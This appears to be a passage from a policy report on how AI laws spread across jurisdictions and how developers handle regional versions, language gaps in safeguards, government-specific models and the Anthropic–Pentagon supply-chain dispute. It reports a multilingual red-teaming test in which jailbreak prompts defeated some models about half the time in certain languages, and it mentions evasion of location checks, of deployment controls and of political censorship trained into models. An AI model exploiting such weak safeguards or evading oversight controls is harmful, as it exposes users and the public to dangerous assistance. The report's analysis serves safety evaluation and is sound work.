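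AI laws show some signs of copying, though they are less clear. The Brazilian Senate's bill, which is not yet law, uses the EU AI Act's term "systemic risk". South Korea's law resembles the AI Act in requiring risk management for the largest models, but its computing threshold matches California's and the one in Biden's revoked order, not the EU's. Korean lawmakers seem to have looked at more than one source.

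ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes funding from technology companies, objects that the EU imposes its rules through conditions on market access, without involving the people affected or considering local circumstances. This objection is stronger against companies that apply EU rules elsewhere than against countries that copy EU laws, because a parliament can debate and amend a law it copies. Kenyans have no vote on a filter that a Californian company keeps on in Kenya because of EU rules, though they have no vote on the company's own safeguards either.

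The Centre for European Reform is more sympathetic to the EU but thinks its influence on technology rules may fade. If that happens, the Centre would blame lawmakers for relying on that influence instead of writing good laws, because the underlying conditions, including the lack of alternative global standards, have changed little. The lack of alternatives is less certain for frontier AI, since California now has binding rules that a developer with offices there has to follow first.

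### The cost of each choice

A company facing a European rule can apply it worldwide, build a separate version for Europe, or leave the European market. Complying with the rule costs K. Applying it to everyone also loses the company L in profit elsewhere, while building and running a separate European version costs an additional F. Leaving Europe means giving up R in profit. In a simple comparison of costs, the company picks the smallest of K + L (one global standard), K + F (a regional version), and R (withdrawal).

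Here are three invented cases, in millions of dollars a year:

| Case | One global standard (K + L) | Regional version (K + F) | Withdrawal (R) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 20, L = 15, F = 40, R = 100 | 35 | 60 | 100 | One global standard |
| The same, but L = 60 | 80 | 60 | 100 | Regional version |
| The same as the first case, but R = 30 | 35 | 60 | 30 | Withdrawal |

The first case could be a rule that makes Wren's developer test for jailbreaks more thoroughly. Customers elsewhere would barely notice, so L is small. In the second, the rule might require Wren to refuse to make a kind of image that many users outside Europe pay for. In the third, the product may have few European customers.

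K appears in both K + L and K + F, so the choice between a global standard and a regional version depends only on whether L is smaller than F. A company may apply a very expensive rule globally if a separate version would cost even more, and it may keep a cheap rule in Europe if confining it there costs almost nothing. In the first case, the company would switch to a regional version if F fell below 15. F might well be below 15 for a filter that depends on the user's country.

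K does affect whether the company stays in Europe. It includes the risk of a fine as well as the cost of compliance, so a rule that nobody enforces has a low K for a company willing to ignore it. L can be negative, because applying the rule worldwide earns money if the European tests help the developer fix a fault that annoyed customers everywhere.

When other countries copy a European law, they make a global standard more attractive to companies. Suppose, in the second case, that countries responsible for half of the 60 in lost profit adopt the same rule. The company now loses that 30 whichever version it builds. A separate version would save the other 30 but cost 40 to build, so the company applies the rule everywhere. Copied laws can therefore change company practice even in countries that have not adopted the rule.

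Companies can also wait to launch, which the formula leaves out. If R is 100 for a full year, launching two months late costs about 17. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 10% chance of a 200 fine, an expected cost of 20, and two months of work would remove the risk. Waiting is then slightly cheaper. A company that doesn't know how a regulator will read the law may therefore delay even though it intends to stay in the market.

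Legal documents are the cheapest thing for a company to vary by region. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries. Some developers, including OpenAI, had a separate policy for Europe. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of successive versions found 3,463 edits, many of them in sections for particular countries or audiences. Product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes. A separate policy takes lawyers a few weeks to write, but it doesn't prove that a company handles Europeans' data differently, much less that its model behaves differently.

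### Keeping each user in the right region

A regional version is useful only if the company can tell which users should get it. The most common clue is the user's internet address. Internet providers use known blocks of addresses, and commercial databases match these blocks to countries. A company can also check the country of the user's account, phone number, payment card or app store.

Clues to a user's location, such as an internet address or a bank card, can conflict. A French student in Boston has an American internet address and a French bank card, and an American on holiday in Paris has the reverse. If the company requires every clue to match, it will lock out many people who are entitled to the service. If it accepts any one clue, it will let in more people from places where the service is supposed to be unavailable. Even a check that is right 99% of the time would give the wrong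 version to 100,000 of 10 million European users.

Some users also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which usually costs a few dollars a month. It sends their traffic through a computer in another country, so the service receives that computer's address instead of theirs. A developer can look for addresses that belong to VPN companies, but many businesses use VPNs for ordinary security, and blocking them all would drive away paying customers.

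According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe*, businesses that use the API can have their requests processed in Europe by creating a new project and selecting that region. OpenAI does not store the project's requests or the answers on its servers. Customers cannot convert existing projects. For new workspaces on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for companies and universities, OpenAI offers to store conversations in Europe.

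Regional processing helps a customer with data protection, but a chemist in Munich who asks for help with a nerve agent should get the same refusal whether the request is processed in Germany or Iowa. Not keeping requests may weaken one safeguard, because the developer can screen each request as it arrives but cannot search past requests for patterns of abuse. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can still demand conversations that American companies store on European servers.

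The controls can also block legitimate users. In *401 error when calling OpenAI API with EU-only geography restriction*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described a Europe-only project that rejected every request as coming from outside the EU. Colleagues had tried from the EU countries of the Netherlands, Italy and Cyprus, and from Switzerland, which is not in the EU. They had also tried the API's European address. One complaint is not enough to tell how common the fault is, and the customer may have made a setup mistake.

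*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of controlling AI while it is being used, such as monitoring requests or limiting what a model may do. Large providers already had the basic technology for fifteen of them in commercial use. But Ansari judged these fifteen ready only if the business running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the control. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five.

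For most commercial rules, a location check only has to keep the company from offering its product in Europe, and a regulator is unlikely to blame the developer for every user who gets around it with a VPN. Location checks are a much weaker safeguard against dangerous capabilities, because the few people who want help with a cyberattack are also the most likely to disguise their location. Blocking European addresses also doesn't always put a company outside the AI Act. If a recruiter in Texas uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a client in Lille, the Act may still apply because the output is for use in the EU.

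### A count of 375 model releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report by the UK-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measured how often companies had launched late or not at all in those markets. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared each model's US release with its EU and UK releases, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

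Of the 375 releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI found 68 cases in total and attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fall into neither group. The 68 cases seem to count a release twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places, because 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68.

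The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model at the time. GovAI identified the leading model at each point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The UK never had to wait for the leading model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European businesses could still use the model through the API from the day of its US release.

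Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the question of whether developers may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text-only models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes two earlier data protection cases. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns, and Meta paused a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts after the same authority objected.

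GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation outside data protection had caused delays. The British figures help to support this, because companies still delayed 7% of their releases in the UK, which kept much of the EU's data protection law after Brexit but never had the AI Act. GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to stricter enforcement and to regulators who took longer to clarify how the law applied to language models. Language may also explain part of the gap, since a developer whose model works well only in English can launch in Britain at once but may prefer to wait before launching in the EU, which has 24 official languages.

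The delays have become less common. GovAI suggests that the companies have built up their legal departments and want to sell more widely, and that regulators have made the rules clearer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held back a publicly released model from the EU or the UK, though they restricted a few models to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American security policy, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

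The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and GovAI calls its attribution of causes tentative. The figure of 56 could be too high, because public sources often consist of what the company chose to announce, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator than to admit that its product was not ready. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period, and the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

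The count also covers only delays and absences. About 89% of the releases reached the EU without a delay, but the figures don't show whether the companies had applied European rules to everyone, built a European version or found little to change. The study is therefore good evidence that withdrawal is uncommon, but much weaker evidence about the Brussels effect.

GovAI's researchers do not argue that delays are always bad. One of them, John Lidiard, said policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA she was willing to accept a delay of up to half a year if it meant the EU could be sure a product was good for people. Many European policymakers suspected the companies of slowing their launches to make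 a political point, CEPA reported.

### Siri AI, Dots and Muse

Three new assistants were unavailable in all or part of the European market in autumn 2026. They can read a user's messages or act on the user's behalf, so they need far more personal data than a chatbot that only answers questions.

Apple announced Siri AI, a redesigned version of its voice assistant, in June and released it in September, but it is not available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their platforms to rivals. In Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*, Apple said that the European Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the law would force it to give any company's assistant direct access to users' private data. Apple had proposed a special European version, and said that the Commission had rejected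 all its suggestions.

Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said that nothing in the DMA prevented a launch, but that an exemption for Apple would give Siri an unfair advantage over other assistants. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* reports that Apple offered to let rival assistants connect through an intermediary system for 18 months, which Regnier called a request to be free of the law for at least 18 months. Both descriptions of the proposal may be fair, because rivals would have had some access during that time but less than Siri.

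Apple's concern about privacy has some basis. In July, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of Android, its phone software, to rival AI services. Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that six of them, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any outside app without certification. Users must still consent, but they may be unable to judge whether a company can keep its recordings of them secure. A competition rule meant to give users a choice can therefore also affect safety. For the other five features, Google may require certification on the same terms as for its own services. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court.

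Apple also loses little by holding out. Europe accounts for nearly 27% of Apple's sales, according to PYMNTS, although that region is larger than the EU, but Apple is still selling the phone and withholding only one feature. In the cost comparison, R is the profit from customers who would refuse to buy an iPhone without Siri AI, which may be a small part of the total. Withholding the feature may also put pressure on the Commission, and the formula does not include that reason to wait.

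By November, Siri AI worked on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches, and Apple could not give a launch date for those devices, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, an article on a German iPhone news site. The exception for Macs fits Apple's explanation, since the Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's. Users in Britain got Siri AI on their phones at launch, but users in China did not, and Apple said only that it was working through regulatory requirements there, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

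OpenAI's Dots is an agent that runs continuously and can send emails, fill in a calendar and buy things. OpenAI presented it in late September and at first offered it mainly to customers on two premium plans in selected countries outside the EU. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI said it had spent the two months in between making sure Dots complied with European data protection rules, according to *OpenAI despliega su agente Dots en Europa con capacidad de compra*, HeadTopics' summary of a report in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

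Some users in the UK and Switzerland also had to wait, although the AI Act is not law in either country. Both have data protection laws similar to the GDPR, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. Or OpenAI may prefer to launch across Europe at the same time. Similarly, in 2024 it withheld ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode from the EU, the UK, Switzerland and three other countries and denied that the AI Act was the reason, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024). But it does not always treat Europe as one market. Its earlier web-browsing agent, Operator, reached the UK about three weeks before the EU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

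By default, Dots works on a separate virtual computer in the cloud and needs the user's permission to reach other data. If OpenAI added these limits during the two months and applied them worldwide, European law improved the product for Americans too, but not if the limits were there from the beginning. OpenAI did not make clear in its brief explanation which happened.

Meta launched its own always-on agent, Muse, on 8 September, and Faisal reports that European consumers still could not use it in early December. Meta does not appear to have given a public reason. Data protection rules are a reasonable guess, given Meta's earlier disputes with the Irish authority, and Muse would also have to comply with the DMA if Meta built it into WhatsApp or Facebook. But a shortage of computing power or unfinished translations could also explain the delay. Anthropic's Claude Duet, released as a research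 preview in October, had not reached European consumers either.

None of this is good evidence that the AI Act is keeping assistants out of Europe. Apple blames competition law, OpenAI cites data protection, and Meta's reason is unknown. The Act could still make the companies more cautious, particularly now that the AI Office can impose fines, but neither Apple nor OpenAI has said so about these products.

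### Who signed the Code of Practice

The clearest public choice developers have made under the AI Act is whether to sign the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but only 21 by 9 September; eight small companies had disappeared and one had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Some of the eight may have realised they did not provide a general-purpose model.

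Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI have all signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta and the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed any of the Code.

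In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised companies that sign the Code that it would focus on whether they keep to it, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a company can decline.

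xAI said that part of the Code promoted AI safety but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that its copyright rules went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. The companies' objections were not mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities.

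### Whether the Code's duties apply outside Europe

A signatory's published safety framework usually covers a model wherever people use it. If Wren's developer decides not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, it has no reason to make an exception for Kenya. The developer also tests the weights only once. To this extent, the safety work the Code requires can protect users in countries with no AI law.

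The duties in the EU's Code of Practice do not extend outside the EU. A signatory must send its model report to the AI Office and report incidents to European authorities by the Code's deadlines. If a Wren agent shut down a hospital's computers in Nairobi, the Code would not give the Kenyan government a right to a report or a say in what level of risk was acceptable. A company that signs makes no promise to users outside the EU by doing so, and no signatory appears to have made one separately.

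It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' worldwide safety work is due to the Code. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, two years before the Code, and the experts who drafted the Code could draw on what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of US state bills, the AI Act and company frameworks, describes governments and companies as having shaped one another's approaches. It finds broad consensus but continuing disagreement about definitions and which developers the rules should cover. California also requires large developers to publish a framework, so a signatory with customers there would need one even if it left Europe.

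A practice would be better evidence of a Brussels effect if a developer started it because of the Code, no other law required it, and the developer also applied it outside Europe. Independent testing is the most promising place to look, because the Code generally requires it and California does not. The evidence would be convincing if a developer had never used outside testers before signing the Code and now used them for every frontier model.

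In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, even though it had signed the Code in full. The pledge had applied to everyone.

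## Whether local versions and languages get the same safeguards

A developer can apply one safety policy in every country and still protect some users less well than others. Suppose Wren refuses to help find a stranger's home address when a user asks in English but gives advice when another asks in Swahili, even though nobody decided that Swahili speakers should get weaker safeguards. In other cases the difference is deliberate, because a government wants a version that avoids certain political subjects or an army wants one that refuses less.

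### Why safeguards can be weaker in Swahili

Wren's refusals come mostly from post-training. Suppose the developer has 50,000 rated answers to dangerous requests in English but only 300 in Swahili. Wren can apply some of its English training to Swahili, because it has learned from ordinary text that sentences in the two languages can mean the same thing. But if that text contained little Swahili, Wren will miss some of the slang and hints that a Kenyan rater would catch.

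Testing can widen the gap. If none of the people looking for jailbreaks speaks Swahili, a weakness already fixed in English may go unnoticed in Swahili for years. Filters have the same problem, since a filter can't block a request that it misreads. In *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information cited English-centred training and testing as a reason safeguards in other languages may have gaps.

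Weak safeguards in Swahili are also a problem outside Kenya, because people can write to Wren in any language from anywhere. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, treats language gaps as a security problem for this reason. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as serious cyberattacks.

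### A joint test in ten languages

Public bodies from the EU and eight countries, including Kenya and the UK (through its AI Security Institute), tested how well safeguards work in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

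The full set had 699 prompts per language, some of them harmless, and covered jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Another language model then graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators checked its grades and overruled it when they disagreed.

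Vij and colleagues call the two models Model A and Model B without disclosing which is which. On average, Model A gave unacceptable answers to 14.9% of the prompts and Model B to 26.3%. Model A's rate was below 20% in every language, and Model B's was below 40%.

Safeguards in other languages generally lagged "slightly" behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The relative increase in unacceptable answers may be larger. If 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 80% in another language, users of that language get unacceptable answers twice as often.

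Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models failed on about half of the jailbreak prompts. A shortage of text can't fully explain this, because developers can find plenty of Japanese and Korean. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so how a developer builds a model can matter as much as the language. One of the two models officially supported only English, so its developer could fairly say it never promised good Swahili, but that would not help the customers of a Nairobi firm that used it anyway.

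English did not always do best. On privacy, Model A gave acceptable answers about 8 percentage points less often in English than in its best other language, and Model B about 14 points less often, which Vij and colleagues found surprising. The 8-point gap may be partly due to chance, because the privacy set had only 148 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about six points for a failure rate of 15%. Comparing English with the best of several other languages also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the best score may be partly luck. The 14-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

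The Canadian annotators found unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English, but they used a smaller set of prompts on privacy and intellectual property, without the jailbreaks that caused the most problems elsewhere.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

Many unacceptable answers began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The grading model often accepted them because of the warning. In six languages, it disagreed with the human annotators in more than 5% of cases, ranging from 6.7% in Korean to 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese figure is higher than Model A's average failure rate. A developer that relied on automatic grading could therefore conclude that its Japanese safeguards were much better than they were.

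Models also produced more nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu about a man's family, one model invented a film career for him and called his mother an "element". An incoherent answer to a dangerous question probably helps nobody, but that protection comes from the model's poor Telugu rather than a safeguard. A later version that learns good Telugu without better safety training could be more dangerous.

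The joint test can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) first described the exercise in February 2025, so both models are now old. The test also ran each language only once, and most languages had few annotators. But in July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still reported emerging evidence that safety training can degrade in other languages, particularly in languages with little data and in prompts that mix languages. Developers have an interest in announcing progress, so a warning from their industry body is good evidence that the gap has not closed, though it may have shrunk.

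The institutes could run the same prompts on a 2026 model to find out. However, they have published the prompts, so a newer model may do well because it saw them during training. A fair comparison would need new prompts of similar difficulty, preferably written by native speakers in their own languages. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not enough. The Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

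### How Chinese rules affect political answers

A chatbot can be fluent in a language and still be designed to withhold information. Chinese rules on political content give developers a strong reason to design chatbots this way, and TC260's security requirements include a test of whether a public service refuses forbidden questions.

A Chinese developer can pass this test in two main ways. It can put a filter on its service in China, or it can train the model itself to refuse. A Kenyan company that downloads the weights does not get the filter, but it does get any political refusals trained into the model, unless it retrains the model.

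TC260's limit on refusing permitted questions is unlikely to protect borderline questions. A historian's question about a banned protest, for example, will probably not be on the list of questions a chatbot must answer, so refusing it would not count against the developer in the test. A forbidden answer, however, could get the service suspended. Developers therefore have a reason to block more than the rules require.

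If developers use mostly Chinese questions for this training, the refusals should be weaker in English, for the same reason that safety training in English works less well in Swahili. An American model whose developer follows no Chinese rules could also give different political answers in the two languages, because censors have removed some views from the Chinese text it learned from.

Comparing a Chinese chatbot in Chinese with an American one in English can easily mislead, because both the developer's country and the language differ. Researchers can separate the two by asking both chatbots the same questions in both languages. They can then run the questions on the downloaded weights as well as in the developer's own app. If only the app refuses, a filter is probably responsible. If both refuse, the developer has probably trained the model to do so.

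Omissions are harder to count than refusals. A chatbot asked about a disputed election might give the official result and leave out observers' objections. The answer looks complete, so the user has no reason to search further. To detect the omission, researchers need a list of the points a full answer should include, and people with different politics will write different lists.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

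OpenAI offers local versions through its OpenAI for Countries programme and says it is aiming for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. In Estonia, it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. That kind of adaptation is not controversial, but the version for the UAE is a harder case because one source said the government hoped it would support the monarchy's political line.

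Local versions may follow local law and reflect local customs, but OpenAI's red-line principles rule out mass surveillance, violence, terrorism, persecution, large-scale manipulation and uses that erode civic participation. In products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, people should also have easy access to reliable information that matters for their safety.

When a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI promises to include a notice in each affected answer and to identify anything it has added. This is a considerable improvement on X's restrictions on Grok, since X did not even name the countries where they applied. However, a government could ban the notice along with the information. OpenAI would then have to break its promise, break its customer's law, or withdraw the product.

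The promises about notices and factual balance cover OpenAI's own consumer products. If the Abu Dhabi group G42 ran the Emirati version as its own service, users there might not get the notices, but the ban on helping with persecution would still apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also promises that the company will never use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. That promise alone would not cover the Emirati version, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than its system messages. OpenAI's broader rule that localisation may not change the balance of facts would cover it, provided the version counts as an OpenAI consumer product.

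Users cannot inspect the weights or the instructions. Outsiders could still check much of this by asking the ordinary and Emirati versions of ChatGPT the same 500 political questions, in Arabic and English, and comparing the answers. They would need access to both versions, and OpenAI could make its promises far more convincing by granting it.

### When adaptation protects people and when it censors them

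A government that asks for a local version can argue that the ordinary one is not neutral either, since the developer chose its safeguards with other countries in mind. A rumour about an ethnic group may be merely offensive in California but start a riot elsewhere. Democracies also restrict some political speech. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, and supporters of the ban say it protects survivors and democracy. Chinese officials regard political stability as part of safety, so to them a chatbot that undermines it is defective.

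The argument against such versions is that the government asking for a restriction may benefit from it. If Wren may not mention that a minister stole public money, the restriction protects the minister and harms users. A chatbot can also hide the restriction better than a censored newspaper with a blank column, because it can write a smooth answer that leaves out the fact. And a company that accepts one government's demands will find it harder to refuse the next.

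Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different restrictions. Blocking sexual images of real people made without their consent is a safety measure because it protects those people, whichever party is in power. Requiring a chatbot to take the monarchy's side on disputed facts is censorship, even if a government calls it safety, because it misleads users and protects nobody from physical harm.

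Elections produce harder cases. If Kenya asked Wren's developer to block false information about where to vote, doing so would protect voters, and anyone could check the correct address. If the government also asked it to block claims of fraud for a week after the vote, the restriction might prevent violence or help the government steal the election. The restriction would be easier to defend if an independent court could lift it within a day and if Wren told users about it. Telling users would let them look for the information elsewhere, although it would not make the censorship acceptable.

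### What the AI Act leaves to armies and security services

Governments also want versions for their own use, many of which the EU's AI Act does not cover. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats this as two exclusions with different origins.

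France, supported by Italy and Sweden, pushed for a broad national security exclusion because it regarded intelligence and surveillance as matters for each state. The EU left the rules on armed conflict to international humanitarian law and to its member states. Recital 24 gives the use of lethal force as an example of what belongs under international law.

The AI Act's national-security exclusion depends on why an agency uses a system. Europol, French intelligence and some German police forces already use Gotham, a data analysis platform from the US company Palantir. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Act stops applying when such agencies invoke national security. The Act could therefore cover Gotham during a fraud investigation but not during a counter-terrorism operation, with no change to the software's safeguards.

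International humanitarian law applies to AI weapons in principle, but it has no specific provisions on decisions by algorithms. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, compared with about 60 at the previous summit in 2024. The document is not binding, and the United States and China did not endorse it. The European Parliament has twice called for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but these calls have no legal effect.

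The Centre for Future Generations calls the exclusion a "blind spot". Supporters of the exclusion could reply that a civilian regulator in Brussels should have little role in inspecting a targeting system, and that armies already answer to national parliaments and courts. These are good reasons for separate rules, but they do not explain why there should be so few. For now, what a military model may do often depends on the contract between the developer and the army.

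### Claude Gov and the Pentagon's demand

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began as a disagreement over such a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national-security customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how its safeguards differed from those of the commercial version:

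| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bans a longer list of uses | Allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

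Anthropic had therefore already given the department a less restricted model than the public gets. The two remaining bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

A less restricted version can be reasonable, because a refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public may only hinder a government scientist. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

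In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

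### What each side argued

Anthropic's case was mainly about what Claude could do safely. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

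The department maintained that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that an army faces operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

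On autonomous weapons, Anthropic had the advantage of knowing how its model fails. The department can test Claude too, but a buyer should want a supplier to warn it when a product isn't ready for a use. The department's objection is stronger on the surveillance ban, because Anthropic was partly claiming that the law was inadequate, and in a democracy a legislature should normally decide that. But Congress had not addressed the problem, and the department could have bought a different model without punishing Anthropic.

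### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department's risk assessment had relied on the idea that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic could not, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

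On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not have to find that Anthropic was hostile. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements on safety.

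The majority was mainly concerned that Anthropic, which trains Claude to refuse some tasks, might also train it to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

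This reasoning could affect other developers, because they also send updates and train their models to refuse some requests. The department would still have to justify each label separately. But a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to remove safeguards in advance, including some that may be unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

Under the two rulings, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it. The wider boycott of Anthropic by military contractors remains blocked. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude from defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

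On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

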